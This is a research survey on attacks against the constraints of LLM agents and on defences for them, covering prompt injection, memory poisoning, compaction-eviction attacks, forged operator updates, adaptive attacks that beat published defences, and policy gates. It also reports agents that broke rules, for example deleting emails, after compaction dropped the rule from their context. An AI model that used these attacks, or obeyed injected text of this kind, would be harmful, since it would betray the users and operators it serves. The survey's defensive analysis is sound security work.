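# Adversarial Attacks on the Memory and Stored Constraints of Language-Model Agents

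## How agents hold constraints and how attackers reach them

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as sending an email or moving a file, and ordinary software carries them out. Companies and individual users put constraints on their agents, which are rules about what an agent may, must or must not do. An attacker can try to persuade the model to ignore a constraint, or can attack the constraint itself where it is stored, such as in a prompt, a file of remembered notes or a settings database. Much of the work on defending agents tries to keep constraints out of the text that the model reads. Whether this makes an agent harder to attack depends a good deal on the type of attack.

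A company might use a language-model agent as an office assistant. The agent reads an employee's inbox, searches shared documents, looks up colleagues in the company directory, sends email, and keeps notes from one day to the next. The company has given it one constraint, which is to send email only to company addresses. An attacker outside the company wants the company's documents.

### What the model receives

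Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, define an agentic system by the loop it runs. The system receives a high-level goal from a person and breaks it into sub-tasks. It then acts by calling tools or other agents, observes the results and revises its plan, repeating these steps until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. People check in much less often than the agent acts. For the office assistant, an action is a tool call, which is a structured request that names a function and its arguments, such as "send email" with a recipient, a subject and a body. Software around the model executes the call and returns the result as text.

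At every step, the model works from a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) called the model input, or context. This sequence contains the employer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the employee's request, the agent's earlier steps, any notes the agent has retrieved, and the full text of a stranger's email.

Developers use role tags to label each stretch of text in a model's context as system, user, tool output or the model's own reasoning. The model is supposed to give a system prompt priority over a user's message, and to treat tool output as information rather than commands. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well models distinguish these roles. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on identical web text wrapped in different tags, so that the probes could learn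 only the effect of the tags. Then they ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening. The tags made almost no difference to how passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored on the "reasoning" probe: 85% with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole conversation inside user tags.

Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that success rose from 2% where their probes measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where they measured the most. That is a correlation, but another of their experiments comes closer to a causal test. They planted forged reasoning that justified a harmful request, then reworded it to keep the argument but remove the model's stylistic habits, and success fell from 61% to 10%. Role training still helps against ordinary planted commands, which most of the models they tested as agents ignored at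 least 98% of the time, but forged reasoning succeeded in 56 to 70% of attempts.

A prompt injection is text that an attacker supplies and the model treats as an instruction. It is indirect when it arrives through a web page, an email, a file or a tool result rather than from the user. Any stranger who can email the employee can attempt an indirect injection against the office assistant.

### Memory that comes back

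External memory is information that an agent keeps outside the model between steps or sessions and copies back into the model input when needed. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a triple (S, W, R). S is the store, W is a write function that uses the current context to update the store, and R is a retrieval function that selects stored entries in response to a query.

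Agent memory can also be classified by its contents. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the surroundings, such as the legal department's address or the employee's preference for short replies. Experience memory records past actions and their results. For example, it might record that an invoice without an order number went through once accounts had approved it. Procedural memory holds reusable instructions, such as the steps for filing an expense claim. Dash and colleagues rate procedural memory as the most valuable target of the three, since the agent loads a procedure and follows it. Agents write to memory in several ways, including during compaction, when software replaces older parts of the history with a summary to save space.

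External memory is outside the agent's context only between uses. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a retrieved entry goes back into the same token sequence as everything else, possibly weeks after it was first written. The agent also tends to trust the entry more at that point than when it was stored. According to Dash and colleagues, current systems don't reliably track where a stored entry came from, and the agent treats what it retrieves as trusted knowledge. Memory poisoning means getting false or malicious content written to external memory so that it affects later behaviour. It needs one successful write, whereas an ordinary injection has to be present every time the attacker wants an effect.

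### Four places to keep a constraint

Training can put a constraint into the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, describes training meant to align the model's behaviour with the values in a published constitution. An attacker cannot change the weights by sending an email. But this kind of training instils general values, not details such as one employer's address list, and it makes behaviour more likely without guaranteeing it. Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect injection. However, it accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, a weakness that an attacker could exploit with a forged permission.

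The employer can instead write the constraint into the model input, usually in the system prompt. Anthropic found that safety instructions in its chat product's system prompt improved the same model's handling of harmful requests. But instructions have a poor record against attackers who can respond to them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recall in *The Attacker Moves Second* that developers' earliest protective prompts were lines like "browsing: disable", which attackers soon learned to override with "browsing: enable".

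A third option is external memory, where the assistant keeps a note about company addresses and loads it at the start of each session. This is convenient because an employee can add a rule in conversation without a developer's help. But an attacker can target the note both while it is in the store and when it is loaded back into the model's input next to a stranger's email.

The constraint can also be kept in a store that only a checking program reads, so the model does not need to see the rule. In *Causality Laundering* (2026), a program called ARM stands between the model and its tools, runs each proposed call through a series of checks, and forwards the call only if no check denies it. A policy gate of this sort for the office assistant would compare the domain of each outgoing email's recipient with the company's domain. *ConfGuard* (2026), which builds a gate for agents that plan industrial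 maintenance, describes a deterministic policy outside the model as the dominant defence pattern.

A constraint store is any place outside the weights where an agent's constraints are kept, such as the prompt, the memory file or the gate's rule table. Rules in the prompt and rules in the memory file both end up in the model's context when it makes a decision. Describing an agent as one that "stores its constraints externally" is therefore not very informative without specifying what reads the store.

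### What attackers try, and from where

Against the office assistant, an attacker could aim to do any of the following:

- delete the constraint: a very long attachment fills up the history, the software compacts it, and the summary leaves out the rule about company addresses;
- rewrite it: a web page induces the assistant to edit its own notes, so that the rule now reads "company and partner addresses";
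- contradict it with forged authority: an email in the style of an IT notice announces that external mail is allowed until Friday, while the original rule stays where it was;
- plant a false constraint or a false fact: a supplier's PDF gets the assistant to remember that it must copy all invoices to an outside "audit" mailbox, or that the attacker's domain belongs to the company;
- do harm within the constraint: an email leads the assistant to send the salary file to every employee, all of whom have company addresses.

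The last kind of harm, an in-policy attack, is hard to handle with any of the four placements because the agent breaks no rule and may not do anything unexpected. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists two goals for an attacker, which are getting the agent to call a tool the user never asked for and getting it to call a legitimate tool with arguments the attacker chooses. In the second case, if the employee has asked the assistant to send out the quarterly report, the attacker only has to change which colleague receives it.

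What an attacker can do depends on their access. The weakest attacker can only supply outside content. In the setting that Dash and colleagues study, such an attacker plants text in pages, documents or emails but cannot read or modify the memory, alter the system prompt or pose as the user. This limited access can be enough. In eTAMP, an attack that Lin and colleagues describe, the agent takes in poisoned content from a web page it visits during normal browsing.

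An attacker who is allowed to use a shared agent has more options. A temporary contractor with an account on the office assistant can talk to it directly, and if its memory serves several employees, what it stores from that conversation may appear in someone else's. The MINJA attack, also in the survey by Lin and colleagues, gets an agent to write malicious records into its memory using only ordinary queries.

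The strongest attacker writes to the store directly. An intruder with a password to the office assistant's rule table can add a domain to the list without any clever wording. AgentPoison, an attack from 2024, assumes direct write access and succeeded more than 80% of the time after poisoning under 0.1% of the stored material. Lin and colleagues warn against comparing such rates across papers, since each paper has its own protocol and denominator. Dash and colleagues exclude direct access and shared stores from their analysis because these are stronger threats than the ones they study. That choice is reasonable, but a defence tested only in their setting has not been shown to work against an insider.

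### The reference monitor

The policy gate is an old idea. Anderson (1972) wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and had to assume that one of them was malicious and could write programs. The report proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do.

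Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must always be invoked, because any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security apparatus and needs the same scrutiny. It must be tamper-proof. And it must be small enough to analyze and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case. A commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system, fell well short of these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of GCOS III ran with that check suspended, even while doing work on a user's behalf. GCOS III also had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

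A constraint in a system prompt does even worse, because nothing guarantees that the model consults it before each action, other text in the sequence can contradict it, and no one can exhaustively test a large language model. A gate can do better. ARM, the program in *Causality Laundering*, is the only route from model to tools, runs in a separate process whose rules the agent cannot modify, and consists of four layers of deterministic checks that engineers can analyse one at a time. However, whether a gate is the only route depends on how it is installed. If the office assistant has a command line with network access, it can send mail without going through the email gate.

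Even a perfect monitor enforces only the policy it has. The core functions of the monitor in *Agenra* (2026) have formal proofs, but it still cannot enforce a requirement that nobody wrote down. It also cannot detect a wrong address from a compromised directory if its rule is to trust the directory. Suppose the employee asks the office assistant to send payslips to Dora in accounts, but an attacker has changed Dora's entry to another mailbox inside the company. The gate lets the message through because the recipient has a company address.

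Whether an action is authorised often depends on what the user intended and on provenance, a record of where a piece of text or data came from. *Kairos* (2026) argues that a monitor can only approximate provenance and that nobody can specify intent in advance, so a monitor that can only allow or block actions must err towards letting attacks through or towards refusing legitimate work (over-refusal).

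### Measuring attacks

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, and some measure of how much useful work the agent still does. They commonly test both on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which has four simulated environments: a workspace with email, calendar and cloud storage, much like the office assistant's; Slack; a travel agency; and online banking. Each environment has user tasks, such as "How many appointments do I have today?", and injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals, such as sending a security code to the attacker's address. The benchmark plants the attacker's text where the agent will read it while doing the user's task. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 pairs of a user task with an injection task; *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*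 (2026) reports over 900 pairs.

Code then inspects the state of the environment to see whether the email went out or the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues chose code over a language model as judge because an injection good enough to fool the agent might fool the judge as well. They report three quantities:

- benign utility, the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking (also called benign task completion);
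- utility under attack, the share of attacked cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects;
- targeted attack success rate, the share of attacked cases in which it carries out the attacker's goal.

Papers still define a successful attack differently. *Render Before Reading* (2026) distinguishes a strict count, in which the agent must complete the attacker's goal with the required arguments, from a relaxed one that also includes botched attempts. The two counts can differ enough to matter. *Bounded Agents* (2026) simulated a model entirely under the attacker's control by inserting the malicious tool calls directly, with no defence in place. The benchmark still scored some of the attacks as failures, for example because the data to be stolen had not yet reached the agent.

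Repeated attempts can also make an attack more likely to succeed, and a stranger can easily send the office assistant 200 emails. VentureBeat, covering the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reported that all 200 attempts to attack the model in a constrained coding environment failed. In a graphical interface without safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, it was 57.1% by the 200th.

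The biggest reason defences seem safer than they are is that benchmarks test them with static attacks, which are fixed texts reused against every defence. An attacker designs or searches for an adaptive attack using knowledge of the defence, or at least feedback from it. Nasr and colleagues used gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search and a competition of more than 500 people to attack 12 published defences. Most of these defences had first reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks achieved success rates above 90% against most of the 12. Two of the defences work only through the prompt. Spotlighting uses special delimiters to help the model tell trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Success rates against these two defences were as low as 1% with AgentDojo's static attacks but rose above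 95% with adaptive search.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous resources, which an ordinary criminal may lack. Ma and colleagues tested an attacker with far fewer resources, who cannot see the model or the defence and learns only whether each injection worked. Over six rounds, a second language model takes a ranked list of earlier attempts, suggests why some did better, and writes a new one. Against PIGuard, a filter that removes suspected injections before the agent reads them, this method raised the success rate on an agent running GPT-4o-mini from 0% with the static attack to 28%. Against three defences that restrict what the agent may do, rather than what it may read, the success rate was 11% or below in every category of task. The models tested were older and smaller than the current best, so the ordering of the defences is probably more informative than the exact rates.

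In the same experiments, GPT-4o-mini was more vulnerable when the user let outside content determine the action, a weakness that has little to do with wording. With no defence, the static attack succeeded in 87.5% of these cases ("do everything on my to-do list"), compared with 63.9% and 43.3% in the two categories where the request itself named the action. "Deal with whatever is in my inbox" also leaves the action to outside content.

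A defence tested on newer models can look effective because the models already resist the attack. *aiAuthZ* (2026) ran AgentDojo's standard static attack against two current models in the banking environment and found a success rate of zero before adding any defence. The models did issue seven tool calls that served the attacker, and the gate under test blocked them, but the success rate was already zero and could not improve. The gate also reduced benign utility from 100% to 80%, because its strict list of approved payees stopped a legitimate first payment to a new one. These figures are rough, since each condition had only 20 pairs of tasks. The office assistant's constraint would similarly block legitimate work when the employee asks it to answer a customer.

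## A constraint erased when the agent's history is summarised

An agent can lose a constraint without anybody attacking it. Suppose the employee tells the office assistant in the morning to send email only to company addresses, then has it work through a long thread about a contract. When the employee asks it to forward a draft to an outside lawyer, it declines. By noon, the software around the model has condensed the morning's history into a summary that covers the contract and the open tasks but leaves out the rule about addresses. The employee asks again, and the assistant sends the draft. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) opens with a similar case. Chen uses the term "governance decay" for the general effect, in which the same model, given the same request, breaks a rule it had been following because compaction has removed the rule from its input.

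### How a summary loses a rule

Compaction starts when the message history passes a token budget, which can be as low as 5,000 to 20,000 tokens. The software then either cuts the older messages or has a language model summarise them. Developers tune this step to preserve progress on the task. A rule from early in the session takes up space and has nothing to do with the current sub-task, so the summary may leave it out.

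Chen measures decay as a difference between two probabilities, with the request held the same:

decay = P(violation | compacted history) − P(violation | full history)

In each scenario of Chen's benchmark, ConstraintRot, an early message states a constraint, a long run of harmless work fills the history, and a final request asks for something the constraint forbids. The request includes all the information needed to carry it out, so an agent that declines does so because of the constraint, not because it lacks information. Code then checks the agent's tool call for the forbidden effect, such as a recipient outside the company's domain.

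Five of the nine tasks involve organisational rules that a model could not guess: no email to outside addresses, email in English only, no status reports by email, database changes in one region only, and no purchases above $100. The other four involve safety norms that models often respect without being told, such as not reading a private SSH key and not deleting tables from a production database. Chen ran each task three times on seven models under seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes. The conditions were no rule, the rule in the full history, the rule followed by compaction, two attacks on the compaction step, and a defence called pinning, tested with and without an attack. The table gives the share of episodes that ended in a violation for every condition except the two with pinning.

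| Model | No rule | Full history | Compaction | Volume attack | Fixed injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% | 48% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% | 44% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% | 26% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% | 19% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% | 7% | 22% |
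| All | 47% | 0% | 30% | 26% | 28% |

No model broke a rule that was still in its full history, but after one round of compaction the overall violation rate was 30%. Two models had higher violation rates after compaction than with no rule at all, and Chen suggests that the summary makes the pending request look normal while discarding the objection to it. Each figure comes from only 27 episodes, so chance could explain the gap between those two conditions. The rise from full history to compaction is well supported, since a larger run on five of the models put it at 37 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 31 to 43.

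Compaction raised violations of the organisational rules from 0% to 50%, but violations of the safety norms by only 6 percentage points. Training had already taught the models to avoid most of the harmful actions, so they still declined when the written rule was gone. Training doesn't cover rules specific to one company, such as its list of approved addresses.

### The summariser and the agent

To test whether the missing text caused the violations, Chen had a separate language model judge whether each compacted history still contained the rule. This check covered five of the models and included the episodes with attacks. Agents never violated the rule in the 90 cases where it survived, but did so in 38% of the 315 cases where it disappeared. That rate is not far from the 47% for agents that never received a rule, as one would expect if an agent that loses a constraint goes back to doing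 what it is asked.

The judges are a weak point, since three of them from different model families agreed only 62 to 83% of the time, and one labelled every rule as dropped. However, Chen also edited summaries directly. GLM-5.1 violated the rule in 60% of episodes when its summary omitted the rule, and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. The model also never violated the rule with an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens, so the length of the history alone did not cause the violations.

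In another experiment, one model wrote the summary and another acted on it. Chen used the five organisational tasks, with 15 episodes per combination:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM had seemed unaffected by compaction, but it broke the rule in about half of the episodes when it worked from another model's summary. Chen concludes that violations depend on the summariser rather than the agent. That is a little too strong, because DeepSeek's summaries led to a violation rate of 93% when DeepSeek acted on them but only 33% when Claude did. Still, a company that tests only the acting model and uses a cheaper one to summarise could miss the problem.

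How the software compacts the history also matters. As Chen cut the length allowed for a summary from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%. The violation rate also rose with repeated compactions, reaching 78% after four rounds. DeepSeek also broke rules when existing developer tools did the compacting, with a violation rate of 95% using the summarising component of LangMem, a memory library for agents, and 100% using a component of Microsoft's AutoGen that keeps only recent messages.

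The source of the rule made the largest difference. Chen tested the same rule in different channels and found that compaction raised violations by 50 points when the rule was in a user's message, 45 when it was loaded from memory and 33 when it was in a tool's output. Compaction did not raise violations when the rule was in the system message, because the software never summarised that message. The office assistant's rule is therefore safe from compaction if the employer writes it into the system prompt, but not if an employee adds it in conversation or keeps it in a memory file.

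### Making the summariser drop the rule

An attacker can try to cause this erasure deliberately. In Chen's Compaction-Eviction Attack, the attacker can only supply outside content, such as a document or a tool result. The volume form uses a mass of harmless-looking text, which triggers compaction and competes with the rule for space in the summary. The injection form uses a hidden note that gives the summariser a pretext for leaving the rule out. Unlike most prompt injections, which add a malicious instruction, this attack removes a legitimate one and may leave nothing suspicious behind.

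The fixed versions of these attacks did not raise the average violation rate above that of ordinary compaction. The rate was 26% with the volume attack, 28% with the injection and 30% with no attacker. The attacks did raise the rate for models whose summaries usually kept the rule. GLM went from 0% to 22% under the injection, and Gemini from 4% to 19% under the volume attack. Claude committed no violations under either attack, though it had committed some with no attacker.

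Chen then tried six injection strategies, built on different pretexts, on three of the models and recorded the best result for each model. On the five organisational tasks, violations reached 100% for DeepSeek, 85% for GLM and 65% for Claude. A pretext about saving space worked on all three, including Claude, on which the fixed injection had failed. The fair baseline is the same bulky document without a note to the summariser, which already produced violations in 85%, 40% and 40% of episodes. The note therefore added between 15 and 45 percentage points, and choosing the best result afterwards slightly overstates the attack's strength. Chen writes that the optimised injection defeats every model, but tested it on only three of the seven. On the other hand, six handwritten strategies are a weak search by the standards of Nasr and colleagues, and a determined attacker would probably do better.

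Even after the rule is erased, someone still has to request the forbidden action, such as emailing a contract. In ConstraintRot, that request is part of the scenario. An outsider attacking the office assistant would have to wait for the employee to ask innocently, or follow up with an ordinary prompt injection that requests the email.

### Pinning the constraint

Chen's defence, constraint pinning, copies each constraint into a separate buffer that the software never summarises. After every compaction, the software puts the constraint back into the model input word for word and checks that the new history still implies it. Pinning requires no training and no change to the model or its tools. In the experiments, it used about 47 tokens per compaction, under 0.5% of a 10,000-token history.

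With pinning, violations fell to 0% for all seven models, both under ordinary compaction and under the fixed attacks. The agents completed 99% of permitted versions of the same tasks, such as emailing a colleague or buying something below the limit, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full history, so they were not avoiding violations by refusing everything. Putting the rule in the system message worked equally well, but an employee who adds a rule in conversation usually can't edit that message. A prompt modelled on Spotlighting left violations at 43%, about the same as no defence, which is unsurprising because a warning about untrusted text cannot restore a rule that is no longer in the context.

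Chen also tested attacks on the pinned rule, using three models and 60 episodes per test. Burying the rule among 15 others had no effect. When a tool's output included a notice that the policy no longer applied, and that notice went through the summariser, violations occurred in 2% of episodes. The most effective attack placed a fake operator update in the recent, unsummarised part of the history, claiming to override the pinned rules. It raised violations from 0% to 17%. When Chen labelled the pinned rule as coming from the operator and not open to change by anything in the conversation, the rate was 10%, or about six violations instead of ten. With so small a difference, it is hard to tell whether the label helped.

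In this attack, the constraint remains intact in the model's context, but the model disregards it because of text from a third party. Pinning a rule preserves its wording but does not stop other text from overriding it. Chen proposes sending genuine operator messages through a channel outside the token sequence, where text in an email cannot imitate them.

### Present, sound and correctly bound

Survival of the wording is also too simple a test of whether a constraint has come through compaction. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, sets a stricter one, called policy-carriage integrity: every trusted policy that applies must be present, sound and correctly bound in the text the model receives immediately before it acts. A policy can fail this test in three ways:

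- eviction: the policy is missing from the model's input;
- semantic weakening: a softer version survives, so that "delete artifacts only if verification Z succeeds" becomes "cleanup artifacts when appropriate";
- misbinding: the wording survives but now governs the wrong thing, as when "don't share this file" comes to refer to a different file.

A summary that makes a rule stricter than the original counts as a loss of usefulness, not a security failure. Of the three, misbinding has the least support in Santos-Grueiro's experiments.

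Whether a policy gets squeezed out depends on how much room there is, and the advertised size of a model's context window overstates this. Santos-Grueiro defines the space actually available as

effective budget = context window − fixed overhead − reserved output

where the fixed overhead covers the system text, the descriptions of tools and the final request. An assistant with a window of 128,000 tokens, 30,000 tokens of overhead and 16,000 reserved for its answer would have 82,000 left for its constraints and everything else. Pressure is the number of tokens of ordinary material divided by the space left for such material once the constraints have theirs. Above 1, something has to go.

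Santos-Grueiro tested how a policy's placement affects its survival by replaying recorded histories from AutoGen customer-service agents and OpenHands coding agents. The replays placed the policy in either protected system state or an early, ordinary message, at pressures from 0.5 to 3. Policies in protected state always survived. When the policy was in an ordinary message, one AutoGen setting with a token limit kept it in 15% of cases at a pressure of 0.5 and in none from 0.75 upwards. OpenHands always kept it at pressures up to 0.75, but at a pressure of 1, one of its condensers always dropped it and another always weakened it.

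This agrees well with Chen's comparison of channels, except on one recommendation. Chen recommends compaction that keeps the oldest and newest turns, because it preserved the rule every time in ConstraintRot. But in Santos-Grueiro's replay, an AutoGen setting of this type kept the policy in only 43% of cases at a pressure of 0.5 and in none at a pressure of 3. This is probably because the method protects a rule only if the rule is in the few messages it keeps, and ConstraintRot states its rule at the very start. A rule that a user adds midway through a session would not be protected.

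The replay doesn't show how often this happens in practice. In the original recorded histories, pressure never rose above 0.113, so nothing had to be removed.

### When the constraints do not fit

Pinned constraints take up space, and an organisation with hundreds of rules may have more than will fit in the space the software reserves. Santos-Grueiro built 48 cases in which trusted policies competed for limited space. When the software pinned policies without checking capacity, it called the model with some of them missing in 25 cases and gave no warning. Extra space reduced this number only to 20. The remedy was to check before each call that all active policies fit. If they don't, the software stops, and can then split the task, ask for more space or refer the matter to a person. With this check, the software stopped in the same 25 cases and never ran the model with an incomplete set. An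 agent that stops in about half of its cases isn't much use, but these cases were chosen to be hard, and the operator can at least see the problem.

ControlCapsule is Santos-Grueiro's fuller design around this rule. A registry outside the conversation records who issued each policy and what it covers. Which policies apply depends on the action the model chooses, so the software first selects every policy that could govern any of the available tools. It places these policies in reserved space and uses what is left for ordinary material. If the policies don't fit, it stops. Once the model proposes an action, the software checks it against the registry. Santos-Grueiro presents ControlCapsule as a reference pattern and reports no measured advantage over a simpler method, which repeats the active policies exactly and checks that they fit. ControlCapsule stopped slightly more often than the simpler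 method, in 27 to 31 of the 48 cases, because of its extra formatting.

Pinning and ControlCapsule both keep a master copy of the constraint outside the history and reinsert it where the model will read it. They differ mainly in what happens when the reinserted text fails to stop the model. Under Chen's design, a model persuaded by a forged operator message can break the constraint. ControlCapsule assigns authority by recorded source, not wording, so document text labelled as a policy remains untrusted data. The model would still read the forged message, but the final check would compare its action with the unaltered registry. That should stop the attack for any rule the check can express, although Santos-Grueiro did not test it. The overload experiment measures only whether text reaches the model, so it gives no evidence that models obey ControlCapsule's policies better than Chen's pins.

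### When a missing rule leads to a forbidden act

Santos-Grueiro also ran 90 trials with five live models, some of which lost the policy under pressure, and the models never proposed an unsafe action. This seems at first to contradict Chen's experiments, in which agents that lost the rule broke it 38% of the time.

The policy was missing or damaged in only 20 of the 90 trials. If models in that situation misbehaved 10% of the time, 20 trials would still produce no violations about one time in eight. The tool descriptions also hinted at the policy in every trial, so the models always had some information about it. Only 60 of the 90 trials ended with the task safely completed, while the rest ended in malformed output or needless refusals.

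The most important difference is the final request. Chen's asks for a forbidden action, such as emailing an outside lawyer, so only the rule would stop the model from complying. Santos-Grueiro's is neutral, along the lines of "finish the task", so the model would have had to choose the forbidden action itself. Both results are believable, because an agent that has lost a rule will take a forbidden action that looks harmless when someone asks for it, while a model with several ways to finish a task may well choose a permitted one.

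Even a neutral request is not always safe. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b to go through an inbox of 460 emails and suggest which to delete, but not to act until told. Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it into a summary, and a scripted user then wrote only "Keep going" or something similar. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them. In one session they describe, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional email, so the agent could break the original constraint without the user asking it to delete anything.

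The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summary had lost the constraint (37%) and in 2 of the 25 whose summary had kept it (8%). When the user repeated the constraint in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one of these, it asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool. Chen's finding of no violations whenever the constraint survived therefore does not hold for every model and task. The percentages are also less precise than they look, because the 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries, each continued five times.

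### Rules that weaken while still in view

A long history can weaken a rule even when compaction hasn't deleted it. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports 4,416 trials of a scripted debugging session with 12 models. At the second turn, the agent read a file with eight rules about the form of its answers. Three required something, such as an incident number, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, a request for a long report tested all eight rules.

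Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. It included the required incident number every time. Gamage argues that prohibitions decay because the model has to suppress a habit at every step while the rule gets further back in the conversation, whereas each answer that includes an incident number serves as an example for the next. If so, an operator who monitors the agent by checking for required markers would see nothing wrong while the prohibitions fail.

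The evidence for a general difference between prohibitions and requirements is weaker than the title suggests. Gamage reports results for individual rules on only four models, and the ban on bullet points accounts for most of the decline. Bans on headings, on the first person and on the word "however" mostly held at 90% or above. Qwen 3.5 failed on one of the required markers more than half the time, and Gemma 4 obeyed nearly every rule at every depth. Some of the decline may also come from the model copying past violations, which remain in its history. Gamage acknowledges this, and that nobody has tested whether a rule such as "never reveal a password" weakens at the same rate as a rule about formatting.

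An attacker could exploit this weakening without changing the rule or issuing any instruction. Some agents load the description of every registered tool into the model input, so anyone who can register tools can add a lot of text to it. Gamage added 20 descriptions of cloud-computing tools, totalling around 10,000 tokens. In Mistral, this lowered compliance with the bullet-point ban from 73% to 50% at turn 5, but by turn 25 compliance was 20% with or without the extra tools. Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions before they fade, at least every 7 turns for Qwen 3.5 and every 10 for Mistral. This is plausible and would use few resources, but the study did not test it.

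*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that actions are affected. GHOST is the paper's name for a failure in which an agent completes a task safely when the final request repeats a constraint, but unsafely when the constraint appears only far back in the history. The paper's benchmark, SCARBench, has 103 tasks in areas such as finance, email and file management. Each task has four versions, which vary the length of the history and whether the final request repeats the constraint. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete a data file but to back it up first. After 84 messages about Kyoto's authors, Japanese writing and Bauhaus architecture, the user asks the agent to resume the deletion.

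These histories are only about 6,000 tokens long, and the experiment involved no compaction or attacker. GPT-5.5 still completed the task but violated the constraint in 12.4% of the long histories, compared with 1.0% when the final request repeated the constraint and 1.0% when the history was short. Under the stricter paired definition, the GHOST rate was 11.5% for GPT-5.5 and ranged from 6.8% to 27.8% across seven models.

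Small risks of this type add up over a long deployment. Shen and colleagues show that if an agent has at least a probability ε of breaking a constraint at each opportunity, given that it has been safe so far, then

P(at least one violation in n opportunities) ≥ 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

If an agent has a 1% risk of violating a constraint at each opportunity, it has at least a 63% chance of a violation within 100 opportunities. Over an unlimited run, a violation is certain if the lower bounds on the risk at each opportunity add up to infinity. If the risk shrinks fast enough, for example by half each time, the agent may never violate the constraint. Repeating the constraint lowers the risk, but a violation will still happen eventually if the risk levels off above zero. This is the argument for adding a check that does not depend on the model.

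### Finding the constraints to protect

Before software can pin a constraint, it must first identify it, which is easy when an operator writes rules into a settings file and harder when an employee mentions in passing that drafts need approval from now on. Wang and colleagues built an evaluation suite, ConPACT, to test whether constraints stated in such remarks survive compaction. They inserted 15 constraints into long conversations, tool-use sessions and research sessions, then compacted the resulting histories with several methods. On average, 17% of the constraints survived. For constraints that real users had written in reports of software problems, no method kept more than 28.6%.

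Explicitly instructing the summariser to preserve constraints helped, but most were still lost. On ordinary chat histories, the instruction raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% with one summarising model and from 3.3% to 37.6% with another. Wang and colleagues retained far more by using a separate small language model, which reads each user message as it arrives and adds any lasting constraint to a registry. After compaction, the software appends the registry to the summary. This raised retention to between 90% and 95%, and in a multiple-choice test the downstream model then chose the compliant answer 93% to 96% of the time. Retention was lowest, at 88%, for constraints on actions, which matter most for security.

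Shen and colleagues' defence, STAR-Guard, extends this idea. A language model examines each user message and stores any lasting constraint in an external library. Each entry records the constraint's scope, the action that triggers it, the rule itself and a version that a program can check. When a later request matches the scope and trigger, STAR-Guard adds the rule to that request. A deterministic program then inspects each proposed tool call. If the agent tries to delete the data file without a backup, the program makes the backup before allowing the deletion. If the user has forbidden the deletion outright, the program blocks the call.

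With STAR-Guard, GPT-5.5 completed no tasks unsafely, and its rate of safe completion rose from 76.3% to 94.0%. In tests on a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, unsafe completions fell from 31.1% to 4.3% with the reminders alone, to 2.1% with the checks alone and to 1.9% with both. The checks alone reduced unsafe completions nearly as much as both parts together, which is some evidence that a constraint can be effective outside the text the model reads. Shen and colleagues also guarantee that no action executes unless it satisfies every active rule, provided the system has detected, extracted and activated those rules correctly.

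An attacker would therefore have good reason to target the extraction step, but none of these studies tested such an attack. Chen's attempts to break pinning all start with the correct rule already in the buffer. The conversations in ConPACT contain no adversary, and Shen and colleagues explicitly assume a benign user and harmless tool outputs.

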